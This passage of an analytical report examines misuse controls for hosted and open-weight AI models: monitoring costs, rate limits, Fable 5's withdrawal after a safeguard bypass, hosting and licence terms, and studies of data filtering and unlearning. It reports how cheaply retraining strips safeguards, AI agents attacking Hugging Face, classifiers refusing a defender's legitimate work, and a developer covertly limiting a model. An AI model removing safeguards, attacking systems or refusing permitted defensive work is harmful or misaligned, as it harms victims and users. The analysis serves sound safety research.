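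Monitoring can cost even more for agents because their sessions are long. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates a monitor's cost from the tokens it reads and writes. If a session has 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once reads 100,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole session after each message reads about 5 million, although storing intermediate results would reduce the cost of rereading. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it monitored all tool-enabled use of the model for signs that the model itself was misbehaving, "with significant compute cost".

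A host short of chips has a reason to drop safety checks that use a lot of compute. The host has to supply that compute, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. Customers annoyed by false alarms can also move to a host with fewer checks. If the checks add only 1 percent to the compute needed, dropping them saves little compared with the possible damage to the host's reputation, but a host with few engineers may not be able to build checks that efficient. A contract with the developer or a legal duty could outweigh these incentives.

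### Quotas for capacity and limits for safety

Rate limits that mainly ration chips are easy to mistake for safety measures. When Anthropic restored access to its Claude Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week. After that, they had to buy credits to keep using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these terms separately from the classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking. Customers could pay to get past the quota, but the classifiers stayed on.

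A company that sets a quota because it is short of chips can lift it when more arrive. A limit set for safety should remain even when chips are idle, and should depend on what the customer is doing or what the model can do. A capacity quota can still hinder misuse by slowing down someone who wants to send millions of fraudulent messages, but it hinders an honest programmer with a large project just as much.

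The effect of rate limits on misuse is hard to measure, because counts of banned accounts do not include fraudsters who give up when requests slow down.

Hardware limits how many requests a user can run on a self-hosted copy. In Epoch AI's example of a rack of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6, each short request takes about 1.5 milliseconds of the rack's time when the rack is fully loaded. At that rate, a single user could run about 57 million requests a day. Few people own such a rack, and someone with a handful of chips could run far fewer requests. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Third-party hosts weaken this protection because they sell access to people who could not run the model themselves.

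### Updating a safeguard and withdrawing a model

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to a small group of trusted organisations. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

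The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic complied the same day, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Vercel, which resells access to AI models, also suspended Fable 5 for all its users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic's other models remained available.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Soon after launch, before this update, Anthropic said its classifiers acted in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, as reported in Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*.

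If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, it could have offered a new classifier to anyone running the model, but nobody would have had to install it. A government order could have stopped American hosts from offering the model, but it would not have affected copies abroad. OpenAI had more control over the prototype involved in the attack on Hugging Face, because it held the only known copy. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and closed off researchers' access.

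This power over a hosted model has disadvantages for its users. Honest customers lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of a technique that few of them had used. A developer can also change a hosted model without telling anyone. Anthropic secretly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, then reversed the policy just after the launch, when researchers accused the company of sabotage (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Someone who runs downloaded weights can keep using the same version.

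### Misuse of open-weight models

There is little public evidence of serious harm done with open-weight models. The reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models show that the researchers breached the licence, but not what they achieved. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that people can retrain open models for dangerous purposes, but this does not establish how common such misuse is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model, but OpenAI could directly observe only the operator's use of OpenAI's own models.

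The lack of evidence proves little, because nobody is in a position to collect it. Anthropic can count the accounts it bans, but people who run downloaded weights have no accounts with the developer. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but suppose, for illustration, that developers discover half of all serious misuse on their own servers and that only one case in a hundred on self-hosted models comes to light. Ten known cases on hosted models and one on a self-hosted model would then imply about 20 hosted cases and 100 self-hosted ones.

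Victims of an attack may not be able to tell which model the attacker used. When Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, it did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards disabled or an open-weight model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later used the company's own records to identify an internal research prototype as the main cause. If a criminal had carried out the same attack with downloaded weights, no developer would have had records to search.

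Hidden misuse is not necessarily widespread. Criminals also have reasons to use hosted models, which are usually stronger and don't require users to have their own hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic still find scams and influence operations on their services, which suggests that many of the people behind them have not switched to running models themselves.

### Marginal risk and the lag of open models

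Marginal risk depends on what people can already download. After the Amazon report, Anthropic tested the same requests on weaker models. Several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the one piece of attack code in the report. By this measure, the gap in Fable 5's safeguards added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the conclusion covers only one narrow technique, not everything Fable 5 could do without safeguards.

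Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that estimates of marginal risk are hard to interpret unless people agree on what to compare a release with. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it tested the model on practical biology questions relevant to weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. gpt-oss-120b therefore added little to what those open models already offered, but a great deal compared with a world without strong open models. OpenAI concluded that publication could add some new biological capability.

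Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. If every developer publishes a model slightly stronger than the best one already available, each can truthfully say that its release adds little, even though the total increase over a year is large. Louie's *GLM-5.2 Closes Most of the Open-Weight Gap in Ten Weeks* shows how fast the baseline can rise. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, launched in April 2026, scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, when Fable 5 scored 60.

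Zhang cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that open models were six months to a year behind the best closed ones. The gap has since narrowed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis scores to estimate that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap is larger in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) put it at six to seven months in October.

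A developer that withholds the weights of a model with new hacking abilities can therefore expect its controls to matter most for about half a year. After that, if the lag stays the same, people will be able to download a comparable model. The lag depends partly on developers' choices and would grow if Moonshot and Zhipu stopped publishing their best models.

Half a year without downloadable weights does not affect everyone equally. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this with separate groups of users. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can look for substitutes by stealing weights, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign model. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, may find a substitute more slowly. If group *i* finds one at an average rate of λᵢ per year, the capability that immediate release adds for that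 group after *t* years is

Δ*C*ᵢ = *q*ᵢe^(−λᵢ*t*),

where *q*ᵢ is how useful the model is to the group. The second factor is the probability that the group would still have had no substitute.

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, attackers gain 39 percent of the release's full value after one year and defenders gain 50 percent. With rates of 0.2 and 1.5 instead, attackers gain 82 percent and defenders 22 percent. Opportunistic criminals have few ways to find a substitute, so they gain nearly the full value in either case. Safeguards inside the published weights might deter some of these criminals, even if skilled attackers could remove them.

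Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards gave the best result in 43.6 percent of combinations. Giving selected defenders early access and publishing later was best in 31.3 percent, keeping the model under the developer's control in 18.3 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions. Developer control was best in 32.3 percent of combinations with wider ranges and in 7.7 percent with narrower ones.

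Commey's model also allows for a delay between publication and use, which matters for an AI model as large as Kimi K3. At the baseline values, immediate publication with safeguards is better than early access for selected defenders only if defenders in general can start using the weights sooner than attackers can. In a chip shortage, a volunteer who maintains software may have to wait longer for hardware than a state agency does.

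### When safeguards block defenders

Defenders who depend on hosted models can find themselves unable to use them to investigate an attack, as Hugging Face did when it responded to the break-in of 9 to 13 July. The company needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents, which meant giving a model large amounts of real attack code. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

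Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. It also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider.

The refusals resulted partly from deliberate choices. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request to analyse attack code can look the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, and Anthropic could tell the two apart only if it knew more about who was asking.

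Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it reported the problem to the providers. It was better placed than most victims to run a large model because it works with AI models every day and had suitable hardware. A hospital or a small business would have found this much harder, particularly during a chip shortage.

A developer of closed models could help defenders by giving verified security teams access to a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. This helps only teams the developer has approved before an attack begins. Hugging Face similarly advises security teams to have a capable open model tested and ready to run on their own computers.

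## Controls at the companies that host open-weight models

Publishing weights lets people run a model unmonitored, but a model as large as Kimi K3 needs more hardware than most people have. Analysts cited in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* expect few users to run it themselves because of the cost. Most would then have to use a hosting company, which could apply many of the controls that Moonshot gave up. How much this limits misuse depends on how easily people can avoid the hosts and what the hosts check.

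### How much hardware Kimi K3 needs

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights belong to small networks called experts, and the model uses only 16 of the 896 experts for each token. As a result, it uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights per token. This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and the chips have to keep all of them in memory.

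At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, K3 would need

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 TB.

The actual download is 1.56 TB. Runpod, which rents out AI chips, explains that Moonshot used 4 bits only for the experts and 16 bits for most other parts.

AI chips usually come in machines of eight. The table shows how much memory eight Nvidia chips of each type have, and a small set-up that can run the full K3 model. The set-ups come from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) and a recipe for K3, both by the developers of vLLM, which is free software for serving models, and from a test by the chip rental company Hyperstack, *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026).

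| Chip | Memory per chip | Eight chips hold | Set-up that runs K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 0.64 TB | 32 chips |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1.13 TB | 16 chips |
| B200 | 192 GB | 1.54 TB | 16 chips |
| B300 | 288 GB | 2.30 TB | 8 chips |

Eight B200s have enough memory for the simple estimate of 1.4 TB, but about 25 GB too little for the real file. Eight B300s can hold the file and have about 740 GB left for the KV cache, the working memory that grows with each user's input. Runpod set up such a machine for 16 requests at a time, with a limit of 128,000 tokens each. Hyperstack's 32 H100s had cache space for about 140,000 tokens in total, enough for five typical requests from coding agents. A minimal set-up can therefore serve a small team but not many customers.

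### What it costs to avoid a host

Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for eight B300s, which is about $1,700 a day or $630,000 a year. Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for its 32 H100s, a reduced rate because the owner can take the machines back at any time. An hour on Runpod's machine costs as much as 4.8 million output tokens from Moonshot. Someone with a few questions a day would pay a tiny fraction of that, and Runpod recommends its shared service to customers with light or moderate traffic.

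The cost of running K3 themselves thus pushes ordinary users towards hosts. It is a weaker barrier to someone with a specific purpose and some money, who can rent a machine for a day instead of buying one. Running the model doesn't take much skill either. vLLM published the command for starting K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights, and Runpod estimates that downloading and loading the model takes about an hour.

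The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for running K3 commercially would cost about $5 million a year at Runpod's price. This limits how many companies can host the model on a large scale, so a developer or regulator would have fewer companies to deal with than if it could run on a single chip.

### Compression

Compression stores each weight with fewer bits, so a model needs less hardware to run. *Qwen3.8*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that compresses open models, lists sizes for the 2.4-trillion-weight model that Alibaba published as part of its Qwen3.8-Max release. The table adds the number of 288 GB chips needed to hold the weights, not counting working memory, and the cost of renting them at Runpod's price of $8.99 per chip-hour.

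| Format | Size | Chips for the weights alone | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, 16-bit | 4.9 TB | About 17 | About $153 |
| 8-bit | 2.6 TB | About 9 | About $81 |
| 2-bit | 657 GB | 3 | $27 |
| Standard 1-bit | 508 GB | 2 | $18 |
| Smallest 1-bit | 397 GB | 2 | $18 |

The smallest version is about a twelfth of the original size. A user can also keep some or all of the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is slower but much cheaper than AI chips.

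K3 is harder to shrink because Moonshot already stores most of it at 4 bits, but Unsloth compressed it to 594 GB and says it can run on a Mac Studio desktop connected to a second device with 128 GB of memory. The qtum version, *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, omits 64 of the 896 experts, compresses the rest to about 540 GB and ran on one machine with eight H100s. Hyperstack needed four such machines for the full model.

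Compressed models make more mistakes. Unsloth measured how often the most likely next token in compressed versions of K3 matched the original's. The 861 GB version matched about 90 percent of the time and the 594 GB version about 79 percent. Unsloth reports a 66 percent match for another large model compressed in the format used for the smallest Qwen file. A different token is often harmless, since many sentences can be worded in several ways, but errors can accumulate in a long agent task. A compressed K3 may write fraudulent messages almost as well as the original, but breaking into a network may require the full model.

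### Ord's argument about inference

The philosopher Toby Ord has made a broader argument that the need for chips limits what people can do with published weights. Developers can improve a model's results by training it with more compute or by letting it use more compute on each request, for example to reason for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that if progress comes mainly from more compute per request, the weights matter less and access to chips matters more. An open-weight model would then be less useful to honest users, who must pay for long answers, and less dangerous in the hands of others. An earlier version of the paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute:

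effective gain = training gain + 0.7 × inference gain,

with each gain measured in powers of ten. Using 100 times as much compute on a request is a gain of two powers of ten. By this rule, it improves the answer as much as 1.4 powers of ten, or about 25 times, more training compute.

Suppose a task normally costs $10 of compute, but a user needs 100 times as much to get a good enough answer. A company with a million such tasks would pay $1 billion instead of $10 million and would probably give up, while someone who needs one answer would pay only $1,000. Ord warns in the October paper, but not in the February version, that some misuse could therefore become easier, such as getting information needed for chemical or biological weapons, because more models could reach the required performance on a small number of tasks. Ord expects extra compute to stop helping only after it has increased by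 a few powers of ten.

Ord's argument is about the cost of long reasoning, which grows with use, whereas the memory calculation is about the cost of enough memory to load K3, which a user has to pay even to ask one question. People running mass fraud or spam have to pay both costs, but someone making a single dangerous request mainly has to pay for the memory, which they can rent for a day.

Both costs are also falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. On a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 percent accuracy in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its price per token was higher, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, which is equivalent to roughly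 fivefold over a year. At the rates Epoch AI gives, work that now requires a $1,700-a-day machine would cost $170 to $340 a day in a year.

A chip shortage only slows this decline. The 48 percent rise in Blackwell rents in early 2026 would offset about three months of a fivefold yearly fall. Epoch AI gives two better reasons for caution: small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, and there is probably a size below which a model cannot be a capable agent.

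Small models have nevertheless improved quickly. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a gaming graphics card when compressed, scored 42.2 on DeepSWE, a test of programming agents, according to Unsloth. GLM-5.2, the much more demanding model that Hugging Face ran to investigate the July attack, scored 46.2. The gap is small, though the companies may have run the test differently. Controls by hosts can therefore work mainly for the newest large models, and only until smaller ones catch up.

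Ord's argument is weakest for well-funded misusers. A state agency or large criminal group can afford to rent a machine today, and can choose one in a country where nobody will ask about its plans. High costs mostly exclude people with little money, including honest researchers and volunteers who maintain software.

### The Kimi K3 licence

K3's licence gives Moonshot AI some legal influence over hosts. It allows anyone to use, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model free of charge, subject to a few conditions.

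The main condition applies to what Moonshot calls "Model as a Service", which means giving others access to the model, or letting them fine-tune it, in a way that gives them meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. A company in this business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if its revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Revenue from affiliated companies and revenue unrelated to AI both count. Interconnected expects almost every established cloud host to exceed the limit, but a new company could spend $5 million a year on 64 chips and earn $15 million a year without needing an agreement.

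The definition excludes finished products that use K3 only for specific features. It also excludes services that merely pass requests to models hosted by others, which seem to include marketplaces such as OpenRouter. A marketplace can see the same customer move from one host to another, so it would be a useful place to enforce bans, but the licence gives Moonshot no control over marketplaces.

The licence also exempts internal use, meaning use that does not make the model, its output or its abilities available to anyone outside the company. A large cloud company can therefore let its own programmers use K3 without a contract. Customers of Moonshot's services or of "certified inference partners" are exempt too, but the licence does not specify how a host becomes certified.

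The licence also requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Willison notes that this requirement was the only one Moonshot added to the standard MIT licence for Kimi K2 in 2025.

The only rule about conduct in Moonshot's licence is that use of the model "must comply with applicable laws and regulations". This adds little, since users must obey the law anyway, and which laws apply depends on where they are. The licence lists no forbidden uses and doesn't require filters, records, customer checks, incident reports or updates. It allows fine-tuning, including fine-tuning that removes safeguards. It also gives Moonshot a way to charge large hosts and a contract in which it could ask for safety measures, but it doesn't require any itself.

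Alibaba requires large hosts of Qwen3.8-Max to get a separate licence, which it could use in the same way. Large businesses that sell an "AI work assistant" also need one, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

### What a contract with a host could require

A developer could use its agreements with hosts to restore part of the control it had before publication.

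Filters are the most direct control. Moonshot could train one set of probes for K3, like those in Anthropic's latest system, and require every host under contract to run them. That would be cheaper than having each host build its own.

The contract could also require hosts to keep records of suspicious requests for a fixed time and to link each request to an account. Without these records, a host that discovers a fraud network cannot check what else its members asked for.

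Hosts could vary their customer checks with the risk. An email address and a payment card might be enough for ordinary use. A host could ask for proof of identity from customers who want very high volumes or to fine-tune the model, since fine-tuning can remove its safeguards. It could also verify security teams and give them a version with fewer filters, so that a company under attack would not have to run a model itself, as Hugging Face did.

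Incident reports could make it harder for a customer banned by one host to move to another. A contract could require the host to report the customer to Moonshot, which would alert the other hosts. But many American companies distrust Moonshot's servers and would not want Moonshot to receive information about their customers. An independent organisation could collect the reports instead.

The contract could set a deadline for hosts to install a new filter after someone finds a way around the old one. Moonshot could withdraw certification from hosts that miss the deadline, and could also deny them early access to its next model. Early access is valuable to hosts. In *How to build a day zero API for Kimi K3*, Baseten thanks Moonshot for sharing the weights in advance, which helped Baseten offer the model on the day of release.

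Hosts could probably afford these measures. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* estimates that serving K3 to programming agents costs $0.10 per million tokens at the chip prices large cloud companies pay. In November, DeepInfra's lowest price was $0.285 per million tokens, for input it had already processed and stored, and it charged $14.25 per million for output. Real services rarely run as efficiently as a benchmark, and hosts have other expenses, but a check that adds 1 percent to compute would take little of that margin.

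Moonshot has less reason to ask hosts for safety measures than for a share of their revenue. Each safety requirement would make K3 less attractive to hosts that can offer a rival model, such as Zhipu's MIT-licensed GLM-5, without any contract. A developer would probably ask for few safety measures unless its competitors or the law also required them.

### What hosts do now

Hosts' published terms mostly cover commerce and data handling. Databricks, an American company that sells data and AI services, publishes specific terms for Kimi models. Customers may not use the models or their output to build a competing product, and may not remove Moonshot's notices. Databricks may suspend a customer at once if it reasonably suspects a breach of these terms, its general agreement or its documentation.

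The page does not mention weapons, hacking, fraud or any other dangerous use. Databricks may forbid these in its general agreement, which would let it suspend a customer for them. But the rules it wrote for Kimi protect Moonshot's business, and they include a ban on building competing products that is not in the public licence. This shows that a host can impose extra rules on its customers for one developer's model, so it could do the same for safety.

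On Microsoft's Foundry platform, Microsoft handles customers' identities, billing and governance, while Fireworks AI runs Kimi K3, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft's notice, *FW-Kimi-K3*, calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems and that different compliance rules will apply. Microsoft is therefore best placed to know who a customer is, and Fireworks to see what the customer asks. The terms allow the companies to share data, so they can combine this knowledge, but a customer cannot tell from the notice which of them would investigate misuse.

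NVIDIA offers a trial of K3 under its own terms of service and notes that it neither owns nor developed the model. In the licence, Moonshot disclaims all liability for K3's output. With so many companies involved, each can plausibly regard misuse as another company's responsibility.

Other hosts advertise that they keep little or no data. Together AI promises "no data retention by default" for Kimi models in *Models / Moonshot AI*, and DeepInfra has a zero-retention policy. Under such a policy, a host can still filter requests as they arrive, but it cannot review a customer's earlier requests after discovering an attack. OpenAI used that kind of review to trace the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents.

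Together AI and DeepInfra also advertise outside audits. Together AI has a SOC 2 certificate, and DeepInfra has both SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These standards cover how well a company protects data and manages its systems, so a host could pass both audits without checking whether customers use K3 to write malware.

Companies that rent out chips know who pays and how many chips each customer uses, but the customer installs the software and controls the data. In its guide, Hyperstack tells new users to create an account and set up billing before renting the machines for K3. Runpod says its dedicated machines have no rate limits and allow fine-tuning, which its shared K3 service does not.

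A rental company could ask anyone who rents enough memory to run a model like K3 for proof of identity. Relatively few customers need eight B300s at once, so the check would not affect most of them. It would catch fewer misusers as compression lets models run on fewer chips, because someone renting two chips is much less noticeable than someone renting eight. The company also would not learn from the check what a customer does with the model.

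### Ways around the hosts

Someone can avoid all these checks by buying the hardware, renting it under a false name, or using a host that earns less than $20 million and has no agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could not stop this by taking down its own download page, because a Hugging Face user has already uploaded a full 1.56 TB copy of the model.

Customers can also avoid the rules by using hosts in other countries. American courts and regulators can act on a contract with an American host, but a host elsewhere may ignore both the contract and the American authorities. It could even advertise that it has no filters. Safety duties that apply only to some hosts may therefore push the worst customers to the others, although a criminal who uses an obscure host takes a risk by trusting it with money and evidence.

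Moonshot would also have to notice a breach before it could enforce a contract. It can spot a company that sells access to K3 without an agreement, because the company has to advertise, but it cannot easily tell whether a host with an agreement runs its filters on every request or turns them off when chips are scarce. Moonshot or an independent auditor could use ordinary accounts to send test requests that the filters should block, and count how many get through. These tests would reveal missing filters, but not poor records or careless customer checks.

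More thorough monitoring reduces users' privacy. Companies send hosts their unpublished code, contracts and medical records, and many choose an open-weight model so that they can decide who sees this data. A host could limit this loss of privacy by storing only the conversations that its filters flag. If they flagged 0.05 percent of traffic, as Anthropic's do, a host with 10 million conversations a day would store about 5,000 of them. But it would then miss operations whose individual requests look harmless, such as a network of fake accounts that requests one friendly message at a time.

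## Safeguards set before release: what experiments show

Someone who runs a published model on their own machines, or uses a host that checks nothing, faces only the safeguards the developer built in before release. These safeguards have to survive further training by people who want to remove them. A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, or train the model to forget it or to refuse dangerous requests. The developer can also test how dangerous a modified version could become, or hold back the weights while monitoring how people use a hosted version.

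### Filtering the training data

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a large collection of general text. If the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject beforehand, the model learns little about it, and later training has little hidden knowledge to recover.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. They searched every document for specialist terms, which a language model had collected from about 24,000 papers. The roughly 8 percent of documents with enough of these terms went to a small classifier, which judged whether each one was about the subject. Because searching for words takes little compute, the filtering used less than 1 percent as much as training the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document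 the word search had caught.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered text. They tested them on a public set of multiple-choice questions about related topics that are harmless to publish. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46 percent, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version that never showed the model the options side by side. Filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

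Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of specialist text, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining.

Filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones when someone supplied the missing knowledge with the question. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the summary of a particular paper. An agent that can search the web could therefore make up for much of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little in that case, because a person could use the same search tool without it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suggest that filtering might still make a model worse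 at searching, since human experts search their own field better than outsiders do and the same may be true of models. They know of no test of this on large models.

Filtering seems to work for precise technical knowledge found in a small share of documents, but it works poorly against general tendencies, such as abusive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. In hacking, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, which limits what filtering could do about the cyber risks that led Zhipu to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights.

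Developers reveal little about their own filters. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none said precisely what it removed or how well the filter worked. Casper and colleagues report that one version of filtering OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and adult content from a new model's training text and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

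### What it costs to undo a filter

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much training. Anyone able to run the first hundred steps can probably run several thousand more. They think the harder part is finding good training material, since the question set and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one attempt to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take about ten hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, or $50 of computing, if suitable data were available.

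Their own experiment used models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They trained five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them but barely affected their predictions for other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. By the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token, it used less than 0.5% of the compute for the original training.

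More precise filtering may last longer. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, since a harmless article can contain a dangerous paragraph. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

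Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with active suppression. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

θ ← θ − η∇*L*(retained text) and θ ← θ + *c*η∇*L*(medical text).

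Here θ stands for the weights, *L* for the loss, ∇*L* for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the step size. The number *c*, set at 3 for the largest model and 5 for the others, makes the suppression steps larger. The table shows how many tokens of medical articles it took for each model to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Method | Model with 113 million weights | Model with 1.03 billion weights |
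|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the effort by 20 in the larger model but by only three in the smaller one. If the trend continues, suppression could be much more useful in models of the size that companies publish. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the larger model's pretraining data. The method also damaged the models' knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine. Measured by loss on biology questions, the damage was about twice as large as with document filtering alone in the smaller model and about a third larger in the larger model.

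Filtering seems far weaker in this table than in *Deep Ignorance*, where models resisted for up to 305 million tokens, but the two studies used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model predicted medical articles as well as a small unfiltered model, which is a low bar. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used larger models and tested whether they could answer specialist questions. The number of tokens a safeguard withstands therefore means little unless the test is also described.

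### Refusal training and unlearning

Most developers rely on refusal training, done after pretraining, to make a model decline certain requests. This changes the model's responses but leaves the underlying knowledge in its weights. Tse and colleagues warn that a few harmful examples can undo this training, and that companies sometimes weaken it by accident when they adapt a model to their own work.

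Unlearning methods target the knowledge itself. One common method trains the model so that its internal activations turn into noise on the unwanted subject but stay the same on other subjects. Another, called circuit breaking, redirects the activations on the unwanted subject so that the model can no longer use them to give a sensible answer.

Further training can undo safeguards that at first look effective. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking suppressed the dangerous knowledge about as well as filtering did. But it failed quickly when the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biology, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing an unlearning method, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

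Inventors of these defences often report better results than other researchers can reproduce. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but even the best defences fail after several hundred training steps when other researchers test them. Inventors usually test against a few kinds of modification, and a defence that withstands one kind can fail against another. Two recent sets of testing tools are meant to standardise comparisons, but neither covers every way of altering a model. Casper and colleagues conclude that such defences can at best make harmful retraining more difficult, because enough retraining will undo any safeguard.

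People do remove safeguards outside the laboratory. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published language models altered specifically to disable their safeguards. Serious misuse of open weights is well documented at least for images, where they cite evidence that modified open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Filtering and other safeguards can still support each other. In *Deep Ignorance*, adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it less able to use dangerous information supplied with a question, which filtering alone could not prevent. But none of the combinations tested withstood further training when the researchers also supplied the information. Filtering can also help a model learn to refuse, despite the worry that a model ignorant of a subject cannot recognise what it should refuse. Rathi and Radford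 found that models trained with medical tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as unfiltered models, while still answering ordinary questions. Models trained with whole documents removed did much worse, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

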